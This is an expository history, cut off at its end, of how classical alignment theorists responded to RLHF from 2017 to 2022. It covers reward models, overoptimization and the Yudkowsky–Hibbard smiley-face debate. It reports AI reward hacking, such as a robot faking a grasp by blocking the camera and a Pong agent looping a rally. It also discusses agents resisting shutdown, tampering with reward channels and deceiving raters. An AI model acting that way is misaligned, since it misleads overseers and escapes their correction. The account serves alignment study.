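# How classical alignment theorists received reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017–2022

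## What alignment theorists expected in 2017 and what the new method did

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Normally a programmer writes the rule that computes the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a neural network could learn that rule from a person who only picks the better of two short video clips. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents this way. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with a method developed from this one.

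When the paper appeared, the field already had a theory of how machine goals go wrong. Much of that theory came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and researchers around Marcus Hutter, whose mathematical model AIXI describes an ideal reward-maximizing agent. These classical alignment theorists mostly assumed that an advanced AI would maximize some identifiable function. Over the next five years, their views on learned rewards ranged from partial approval to the belief that choosing the goal had never been the hardest part.

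### The explicit-utility picture

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The explicit-utility picture is the assumption that an advanced AI will have such a function, predict where each available action leads, and choose the action with the highest expected score. Safety then depends on which function the AI is given. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an earlier paper on machine goals, makes the assumption explicit by taking as its subject "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". The paper contrasts this design with the reinforcement learners of its day, whose only goal is expected reward and which may hijack the reward.

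Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the picture with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google whose transcript MIRI published, took the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron and treated the spell as a computer program. (Yudkowsky had used the same cauldron in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*.) Mickey first writes a scoring function:

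$$U_{broom} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

He then writes a routine that looks through the possible actions *a* and outputs one with a high expected score:

$$\underset{a \in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U_{broom} \mid a]$$

"Sorta", because no real program has time to evaluate every action.

The first problem with Mickey's function is that it leaves out much of what he cares about. Soares wrote down a sample: minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if the result is funny, minus 1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and a great deal more. The second problem is that the program maximizes an expectation. Suppose it puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9%, and that forty more pails would raise it to 99.99% while flooding the room. The extra pails would raise the expected score on U_broom by 0.0009 and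 lower the score on Mickey's own scale by about 10. The program computes only the first number, so the broom keeps carrying water, and a goal that looked modest becomes open-ended. Mickey also can't count on switching the broom off, since a shutdown lowers the expected score and a capable enough search will find ways to prevent one.

Soares quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for the general form of the worry. If a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care a good deal about one of those.

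*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applied the point to an actual proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognize happy faces, voices and gestures, and then building an AI that produces as many recognized signs of happiness as it can. Soares replied that the best way to score well on that measure is to manufacture vast numbers of animatronic dolls. Hibbard's count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the thing people want. The proxy works well in ordinary life because nearly everything that looks happy is a person whose happiness matters, but an optimizer can create situations where that is no longer true. Forbidding specific plans does not help much, because an AI that cannot make dolls can drug people instead, and one that cannot use drugs can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

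The example rests on a thesis Soares took from Yudkowsky, that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex in that no short formula generates all of them, and fragile in that an error along one dimension could destroy nearly all the value of an outcome. Soares assumed this thesis and wrote that arguing for it was beyond the scope of his paper. His argument that optimizers run to extremes also rests partly on an analogy with linear programming, where the maximum always lies at a corner of the permitted region. He had one laboratory case, from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Cases like this make it credible that a search will find solutions outside the range its designers had in mind. The claim that small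 errors in a goal are generally fatal is much stronger, and it depends on the assumption that human values are fragile.

### Learning the function instead of writing it

Years earlier, MIRI's researchers had rejected the plan that the broom story might suggest, which was to write out Mickey's full list by hand. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical research agenda, called a machine-readable statement of the operators' intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They compared the problem to recognizing cats in photographs. Nobody can write a rule for it, but programmers can build a system that learns to do it from examples, and an AI might learn values from training data in the same way.

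Value specification, which Yudkowsky (2015) called *The Value Loading Problem*, is the problem of obtaining a function that ranks outcomes as humans would want them ranked. Value learning is one approach, in which a machine infers the function from data about people. The wiki entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Outside MIRI, Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied a hazard specific to this approach, that the values an agent already has may lead it to manipulate the process by which it learns values. MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* announced that half the team would work on specifying goals and guarding against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, wrote that any hope of specifying human values requires systems that learn them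 inductively, "via, e.g., reinforcement learning".

Soares diagrammed the resulting design in his 2017 talk. It still had an explicit function, U, but a value learning process produced U from information about people. The sorta-argmax routine then took U and produced actions. He thought the critical work was designing the learning process and connecting it properly to the sorta-argmax routine.

The theorists had several reasons to think the learning would be hard. One was that an AI could understand its operators' wishes accurately and still pursue something else, just as humans know that sex evolved for reproduction and use contraception anyway. Soares described another reason in the MIRI transcript. A system with a false belief about the world tends to score worse on its own objective, so it has an incentive to correct the belief. It has no such incentive to correct a slightly wrong objective,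 because pursuing that objective does not lower its score.

Soares illustrated a problem with training data by retelling an old machine-learning parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden in woods. Someone had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, so the classifier learned to measure brightness. Similarly, if a system is trained on scenes of happy people labelled good and scenes of suffering labelled bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour smiling dolls, because the data include no dolls labelled worthless. Soares wanted a system that identifies what its training data leave ambiguous and asks the operators, but he doubted that it would ask the most important questions first, since it might spend a week asking about wind patterns before it asked whether the happy figures need brains.

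He also already objected to the simplest scheme, in which a user sends the machine rewards directly. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could take control of the reward channel. So he wanted goals that refer to outcomes in the world, rather than rewards based only on what the system's sensors register.

In February 2017, four months before the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Yudkowsky (2017) published *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved* on Arbital, a wiki where he wrote up alignment problems. He granted that the program that identifies human values might be simple even though the values are complicated, since the complexity could come from the data. But nobody, he wrote, had proposed a satisfactory algorithm that takes in observations of people and returns their values, or even one that returns a good target for a "Task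 AGI", a general AI confined to limited jobs. To meet his standard, someone would in effect have to make a formal proposal that survived criticism. Critics in this circle would, among other things, imagine a much smarter system in place of the present one. Taylor and colleagues, for example, would reject any solution that depends on the AI failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

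### How the 2017 method works

Three of the paper's authors, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, worked with OpenAI. The other three, Leike, Martic and Legg, were at DeepMind and described the work for a general audience in *Learning through human feedback* (2017). Some of the six were close to the theorists. Shane Legg had devised a formal measure of machine intelligence with Hutter, and Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with Christiano for some of the topics on their agenda. The stated motive was also familiar to the theorists. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) opens with the aim of removing the need for humans to write goal functions, on the grounds that a simple proxy for a complex goal can produce dangerous behaviour.

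The method uses two neural networks. The policy chooses actions, and the reward model predicts which of two behaviours a person would prefer. The policy starts by acting at random. Software shows a person two clips of its behaviour side by side, each one to two seconds long. The person marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair. The reward model trains on the accumulated answers, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy using the reward model's output as the reward. These steps run at the same time, so the person keeps judging new clips as the policy changes, and the reward model keeps learning from those judgments.

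The mathematics lies in getting from choices to scores. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and adding these up yields a total for the clip, r_A or r_B. The model's probability that the person prefers clip A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A) + \exp(r_B)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

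If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B has a total of 1, then P(A ≻ B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if the person picks B, which leads to a larger correction. In the second case, the slope of the loss is 0.73 for each score, in opposite directions, so a correction of one full step would lower A to 1.27 and raise B to 1.73. The predicted chance of the person picking A would then be 39%. In a real network, the correction changes weights that all clips share, so one answer also moves the scores of similar clips that nobody has watched, and a small number of answers can cover a large amount of behaviour.

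The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same, so comparisons cannot fix a zero point for the reward, and the researchers rescaled it to a standard range. They also allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random. This assumption lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps all predicted probabilities at 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

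To decide which pairs to show, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

### What it achieved and where it broke

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, based on backward rotation with small bonuses for height and speed. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant. In the racing game Enduro, the method taught a car to stay level with its rivals, even though the game's score rewards passing them.

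The team also tested the method on tasks with known scores, but hid the scores from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. Human feedback beat the standard algorithm on Enduro because raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert, it never got the agent past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues were blunter than the joint paper, writing that the system failed to work at all on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout".

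The low cost of human feedback made the method practical. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated the labour at about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing at about $25. Researchers had long studied learning from human ratings or rankings, and Christiano and colleagues claimed to have extended it to deep reinforcement learning and more complex behaviour. The evidence that non-experts can teach such systems is a little weaker than the publicity implied. Contractors gave the feedback for most of the robotics tasks, but the researchers gave it for the backflip and the other new behaviours, and each robotics result with human raters came from a single run.

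The theorists were more interested in the method's failures. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model later had to score situations unlike any that a person had judged. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking and explained that the reward model overestimates rewards in unfamiliar situations, which the policy then learns to reach. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training.

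In another experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. Collecting more comparisons without the lines would have made the problem worse, because the raters had been approving the false grasps.

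### The part of the diagram that the method filled

In Soares's diagram, the comparisons and the reward model take the place of the value learning process. This was an advance, since MIRI had asked for a process that learns an objective inductively, and this one ran on real tasks, with human feedback, for a few dollars. It even included a rough version of the questioning that Soares wanted. It chose which pairs to show people by looking for disagreement among the reward models, which suggests that the data are ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues called this way of choosing pairs "a crude approximation" and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking them at random.

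The learned function is explicit in a weaker sense than U_broom. Anyone can run it on a clip to get a score, but reading its weights won't show whether a term about flooded workshops is missing.

The researchers used standard algorithms with their usual settings to maximize the learned reward. The procedure included nothing to make the policy stop at a good enough result or avoid situations in which the reward model was unreliable, and the Pong rally shows the effect of that omission in a weak agent. Goodhart's law concerns whether proxies in general fail under such optimization. The method also left open whether a trained policy comes to pursue the reward it was trained on, a question that researchers later named inner alignment. Soares had raised it in his talk with the example of natural selection, which optimized only for genetic fitness but produced humans, who want other things.

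The reward model also didn't meet Soares's standard. He had asked for goals about outcomes, but the 2017 reward was a function of observations and actions, trained on what a person could see in a clip. The grasping robot could therefore earn reward by only appearing to grasp the object. The experiments could not test the more serious worries, that an agent might manipulate what it was taught or take control of its reward channel, because the Atari and robot agents had no action that could affect the rating software or the researchers.

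For the one-legged robot's ordinary task, the contractors were instructed to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. Their answers therefore recorded how well a clip fitted a goal that the researchers had already chosen and put into words. Such judgments are enough to teach a backflip, but they provide little evidence about whether comparisons could recover what people value when nobody can write the instructions.

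"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" met the Arbital standard's demand for an explicit algorithm, including the loss function. It did not argue that the algorithm would still work with a far more capable policy, and its claims were more modest. It described better communication of human objectives as "a significant step" towards addressing concerns about misaligned AI, and its stated hope was eventually to make learning from preferences as easy as learning from a programmed reward.

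## The view that learned rewards partly answer the specification problem

People can often recognize good behaviour that they cannot define. A person comparing two clips of Mickey's enchanted broom would rate the one with the flooded workshop lower, even if no programmer had thought to include flooding in the reward function. On the hopeful reading of the 2017 method, a machine could learn values from such comparisons, including values that nobody knows how to write down.

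### The first reactions

In a June 2017 discussion thread, Vladimir Slepnev, a decision theorist who posted online as cousin_it, called the paper very impressive but said he disliked how much "neural network black magic" it contained. As an example, he quoted a passage of technical settings, including a learning rate scheduled to reach zero after 80 million steps, although the runs stopped at 50 million. He asked how much of this was necessary and how much someone could work out from first principles.

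Christiano replied that the goal is to turn AI that works into AI that works and does what people want, so the unexplained settings matter little because designers can copy them from the original AI. Amodei added that the team had deliberately taken a standard system and added feedback to it, changing little else apart from giving the agent more incentive to explore and choosing a few settings for the reward model. He agreed that simpler designs were desirable, partly for safety, but did not think they were essential.

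Slepnev thanked him and called the work the most hopeful thing he had seen about AI progress in years. He suspected that his complaint came from his background in "neat" decision theory. The promising new idea used mathematics that felt "stubbornly alien" to him, so he could not jump in and help.

Unlike MIRI's researchers, Christiano was willing to leave the capable part of the system unexplained, as long as the part directing it was simple and could be added to any design. This answers Slepnev's question about the settings. It also makes the whole approach depend on whether the added part keeps working as the rest of the system improves, which experiments on Atari games could not establish.

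MIRI's next newsletter, *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), lists the paper under "News and links" without comment. The other items in that list have no comment either, so this is poor evidence that MIRI had a low opinion of the paper.

The researchers who developed the method were also closer to the classical tradition than Slepnev's impression that its mathematics was alien might suggest. Jan Leike, like Legg, came from Hutter's circle, and he and Hutter had studied why even an ideal Bayesian agent can fail to find the best policy if it explores too little. In its February 2017 newsletter, MIRI named Leike, by then at DeepMind, as a research adviser.

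### Reward modeling as a general solution

This group gave the fullest statement of the hopeful view in November 2018. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Their proposal kept the 2017 division of labour, in which a reward model learns what to achieve and reinforcement learning trains the agent to achieve it.

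Leike and colleagues assumed that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough. They reasoned that most humans learn what others want, and that machine learning had already succeeded with fuzzy concepts such as cats, the example Soares and Fallenstein had used in 2014. They added that some intentions may have no precise formal statement, in which case learning is the only way to specify them.

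They also assumed that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If so, users can train agents to do things the users could not do or demonstrate themselves. For example, in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an impractically long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

The ambition was large. MIRI's researchers and others had catalogued ways for an agent's incentives to go wrong: it may resist being switched off, cause side effects, cheat when nobody is watching, escape its confinement or create further agents to help it. Leike and colleagues hoped to deal with all of these at once, since each is a concept that people understand and could therefore teach. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* they supported the hope with a short existence proof. Let *H* be the set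 of all histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did, that avoid every such problem. Define a reward that depends only on membership in that set:

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *H* is not empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will behave acceptably. (Strictly, the agent must also be able to guarantee a history in *H*, which bad luck could prevent.) The proof stays within the explicit-utility picture, in which the goal is to find a function that is safe to maximize. It shows that such a function exists, but it moves the whole difficulty of value specification into the test for whether a history belongs to *H*. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, noting that a reward model might be too small to represent the function, need too much data to learn it, or generalize wrongly from the data it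 had.

Some outcomes are too complicated for a person to judge without help. To reward an agent for writing a good fantasy novel, for example, the user would have to read every draft. Leike and colleagues proposed first using ordinary feedback to train simpler agents to summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The user would then judge the novel with these agents' help. They called this recursive reward modeling. At each step, agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent *A*ₖ.

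The scheme works only if evaluation can be split into easier parts without leaving anything out. If the user and the helpers neglect some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may push it in an arbitrary direction, as Russell said of variables missing from an objective. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a breakdown and another could look for omissions. They left open whether early agents' mistakes would grow or shrink along the chain, but argued that if the errors stay bounded and each step yields an aligned agent, one could reason about the whole chain as in a proof by induction.

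### The obstacles its authors listed

Leike and colleagues described five obstacles, any of which might prevent the approach from scaling. One was that it might need more feedback than people could provide, although they thought agents that had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation from broad experience could need less. People would then only have to point to those concepts instead of teaching them from scratch.

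A harder problem is that any reward model can become unreliable in situations unlike those people have judged, as the one behind the Pong rally did. Leike and colleagues noted that this can happen because many networks extrapolate linearly far from their data, so the estimated reward for an extreme input can grow towards infinity.

The third obstacle, reward hacking, includes the exploitation of such errors. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose during training while the actual game score fell sharply. Continued feedback helps, as Christiano and colleagues had already concluded. Leike and colleagues described whether better reward models could overcome the problem in practice as "possibly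 the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Even without freezing, the learned rewards tracked the true score well in some of the nine Atari games, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye.

An agent might also tamper with the process that computes its reward, the danger Soares had raised about reward channels. Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from within the game, so in theory an agent could use this to raise its own score. Leike and colleagues found such examples somewhat contrived. They suggested an agent that plans ahead and evaluates each imagined future with its current reward model. Such an agent gains nothing by altering the reward model, because the current model would score any plan to do so.

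Outside simulations, an agent must also avoid some outcomes the first time. A cooking robot, for example, would have to learn not to use poisonous ingredients without trying them. The last obstacle is a gap between the reward and the result. Even with a correct reward model, the trained agent may behave as if it were optimizing something else. Leike and colleagues attributed this mostly to ordinary failures of training, such as too little exploration. They said less about the possibility that worried Soares, that an agent might competently pursue a goal of its own.

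They claimed that reward modeling was the most promising direction to explore, not that they had a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

### Summaries that people preferred

The strongest experimental support in this period came from work on language. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, on a team Christiano led at OpenAI, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Summarization suits the hopeful argument because readers can recognize a good summary but have trouble defining one. The standard automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the overlap between a summary and a reference text, and researchers had long complained that it tracks human judgment poorly.

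The team began with language models in the style of GPT-3, already trained to predict text. They trained these models further on a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts to imitate the summaries that users had written of their own posts, and used the result as the starting point for the policy. Paid labellers then read posts and picked the better of two summaries, making 64,832 comparisons in all. The team trained the reward model on these comparisons with the same kind of loss as in 2017, except that it scored each summary as a whole instead of adding up scores for successive moments.

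An earlier project at OpenAI had run into trouble because labellers rewarded summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers trained the labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So people have some shared sense of which summary is better, but they still often disagree. The labellers' agreement with researchers also shows that they had learned the researchers' standard, which was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else.

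In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to score well on the reward model, subject to a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from the supervised model. For a post *x* and a summary *y*, the full reward was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π is the policy's probability of writing that summary, and π₀ is the supervised model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With some algebra, one can show that the policy with the highest expected *R* is

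$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose one summary scores 3 and has a 1% probability under the supervised model, while another scores 2 and has a 20% probability. If β is 0.5, the ideal policy still writes the second summary about 2.7 times as often as the first. If β is 0.1, it writes the first about 1,100 times as often. A strong penalty therefore produces a policy that mostly imitates but favors outputs with higher scores. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy approaches the pure maximizer of the explicit-utility picture, which picks the highest-scoring output however odd it is.

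Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback did better than both. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* still reports a preference of about 65% after correcting for length. Labellers also gave its summaries a perfect overall mark 45% of the time, against 23% for the Reddit users' summaries.

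Beating the reference summaries is a modest standard, since Reddit users write them casually and with varying quality. The labellers who judged the results also applied the same standard that had shaped the training data, which favours a model trained on their preferences. The results on news articles are more informative. Without any further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote news summaries that were almost as good as those of a model trained on that task, and about half as long. The reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of the news comparisons, while labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%.

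The reward model also responded to some of the meaning of the text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of the time that a separate group of people preferred it. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When the improvements made a summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

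All of this took more labour and computing than the 2017 experiments. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one specialized processor running for 320 days.

### The curve

Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effects of over-optimizing the reward model. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped, and eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Samples from the most heavily optimized policy were garbled and often ended with the same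 rude phrase.

This is overoptimization, which researchers at OpenAI studied in much more detail in 2022. The curve partly supports both sides of the argument. It confirms that a learned reward can fail in the way the classical theorists expected of proxies, even when the reward model predicts ordinary preferences well. But the failure was gradual, and the peak came at summaries that people liked. ROUGE did worse when it was optimized. In a simpler test, the researchers generated many summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of summaries, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner and at a much lower level than under any of the learned reward models.

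Learning the proxy from people therefore improved on writing it by hand, but researchers still needed to know when to stop optimizing against it. Stiennon and colleagues could find the point after which further optimization made the summaries worse, because a labeller could read a Reddit post and judge the summary independently of the reward model. They wrote that they wanted to extend the method to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, where finding that point would require some other source of reliable judgments.

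### What Yudkowsky thought of it

Yudkowsky had published strong objections to Christiano's wider research programme in 2018, so his response to the summarization paper helps show how far the hopeful view had spread. The clearest record of that response is from March 2021, when he commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed that researchers practise alignment on models that already hold more information about a fuzzy subject than some people do. Her example was getting GPT-3 to give the best health advice it could, when its trainers might know less about illness than it had learned.

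In her draft, Cotra guessed that most researchers at MIRI considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. After Yudkowsky objected that her account of MIRI's attitude to outside research was unfair, she wrote a new summary of his position. She wrote that he felt "cautious relative optimism" about such work compared with other alignment work outside MIRI, had been "reasonably positive" about the summarization paper when it came out, and was happy to see more work like it. Yudkowsky endorsed this summary. Cotra thought that Evan Hubinger, another MIRI researcher, held a similar view, but she did not know what the rest of MIRI thought.

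Yudkowsky's comments explain the approval. Human feedback is expensive, so anyone who relies on it has to get more than usual out of each judgment. He thought the summarization researchers had done this. They had not looked inside the model, but they had "at least found a higher-leverage way to apply external pressures". He also ranked such work closer to research on reliability and interpretability than to experiments in toy grid worlds.

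He wanted access to the system's thinking, which the work did not provide. GPT-3 seemed to contain medical knowledge that nobody could locate or tell it to use, and he would have preferred work on that problem to a better training signal. He also raised a problem that the Reddit task had avoided. Some outputs fool people, and a system that searches for outputs people will approve of may find them, more reliably as it becomes more intelligent. He saw a possible experiment in Cotra's proposal, in which researchers would train a system with people who are easy to fool and check its answers with people who are harder to fool. The check would be informative only if researchers did not repeat it too many times or try it with too capable a system.

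His optimism was relative, in that he could endorse the experiment as better than most of the alternatives and still expect the overall effort to fail. In the same comments, he agreed with Cotra that practice on existing models was valuable, and then worried about "how very far underwater we are".

### Wentworth's odds

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offered a different reason for hope in 2020. He agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that human values are complex, but argued that a machine might learn them anyway. Trees are complicated too, yet many neural networks trained on images develop a simple internal marker for "tree", such as a single neuron. Wentworth explained this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps only the information about a thing that matters at a distance. Training a network to predict the world with limited computing power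 should favor such concepts. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

A network can contain a concept of human values without acting on it, so Wentworth imagined a further stage of training on data about what people want. He assumed that any such data would be only a proxy for what they want. But if the network already contains the concept, the easiest way for it to score well may be to use real human values as a proxy for the trainers' proxy.

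This works only if the data is good enough to single out human values among the network's concepts, but noisy enough that the network does not learn to model the data-collection process itself, which would let it score even better. Wentworth was not sure that any data could meet both conditions. Even if the network had the simple representation, he put the chance of success by this path at 10 to 20%. Multiplying by his 70% gives 7 to 14%, and his stated overall figure was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was a form of deception in which researchers keep whatever seems to work and so select systems for looking right.

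Feedback may also pick out the wrong concept. A network that predicts human writing well will have learned both what people value and what various groups of people say about values. Because feedback consists of what people say, it may fit what one of those groups says about values better than what people value.

The summarization experiment had the two stages Wentworth described, training first on prediction and then on human judgments. Its success on news articles fits his suggestion that feedback can draw on concepts a network already has. But the reward model rated long summaries more highly than its readers did, so it had not simply learned their idea of a good summary.

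## The view that a learned reward is one more proxy

The bias towards long summaries was a minor fault in a reward model that otherwise predicted people's choices well. According to an older objection, such faults become serious once a system optimizes hard enough to exploit them. On this view, a reward learned from people is still a proxy, and good predictions on ordinary cases are weak evidence of what will happen when a powerful optimizer maximizes it. Yudkowsky made this argument more than a decade before the 2017 paper, against a proposal that resembled the paper's method in several ways.

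### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted engineers to train a system to recognize happy people, then build it into more intelligent machines as their fixed values. In later terminology, this meant training a reward model, freezing it, and training a policy against it. Soares later responded to the proposal with an example involving animatronic dolls.

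Yudkowsky objected, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in a mailing-list reply, that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a measure. He added that the plan would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. In 2006 he circulated a draft book chapter that used molecular smiley faces covering the galaxy as the example instead.

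Hibbard (2006) answered in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. In a public response, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a face.

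Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as somebody wishes. A superintelligence would notice every difference between a molecular smiley and a smiling person. But suppose its training data consist of three human smiles marked "plus" and a collection of dogs, cats and boats marked "minus". A rule that counts only human smiles fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that also counts molecular smileys. Greater intelligence does not make the system choose the rule the programmers had in mind. He made the same point with the parable of the tank classifier. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photographs and been dismayed when the network learned to find tanks.

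Yudkowsky quantified the problem in *Magical Categories* (2008). A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic number of labels is consistent with an astronomical number of these sortings. The rule a learner adopts therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

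The same count applies to pictures of cats, and networks do learn to recognize cats, so we can't conclude from the count alone that a learner will settle on a bad rule. Yudkowsky's argument about timing, from his first reply to Hibbard (Yudkowsky 2006), is harder to answer. He argued that a weak AI cannot cover the galaxy with smileys, so its trainers never mark that outcome as wrong. Once the AI is strong enough to do it, a vast number of tiny smiles far outweighs the trainers' frowns.

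He also argued that a perfect smile detector would fail. An AI maximizing real human smiles could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. It would have learned exactly what a smile is, but people wanted happiness and only used smiles to measure it.

By this time Hibbard had changed his design. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the machine keep relearning how to recognize people and their happiness, using people's agreement as the reinforcement. A separate process would learn behaviour that made them happy. This is close to the 2017 arrangement, in which people go on judging clips while the policy trains. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He replied that if agreement defines happiness, the AI could make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

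Hibbard eventually conceded part of the argument. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that his AI would increase its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy, and he connected this to a general problem of reinforcement learning that Hutter had described in 2005. He still considered the smiley-face claim mistaken but called it moot.

Yudkowsky extended the story to value learning in general in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). He added that experiments would seem to validate the method until the AI was capable enough to make molecular smileys. This version is difficult to test because, if it is true, every experiment on a system that is still weak should succeed.

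### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these stories is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for control purposes. In December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, argued that the name covers at least four mechanisms, which he illustrated with height as a proxy for basketball skill. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later treated them more formally. Both texts concern proxies in general, but each mechanism has a counterpart in a reward model.

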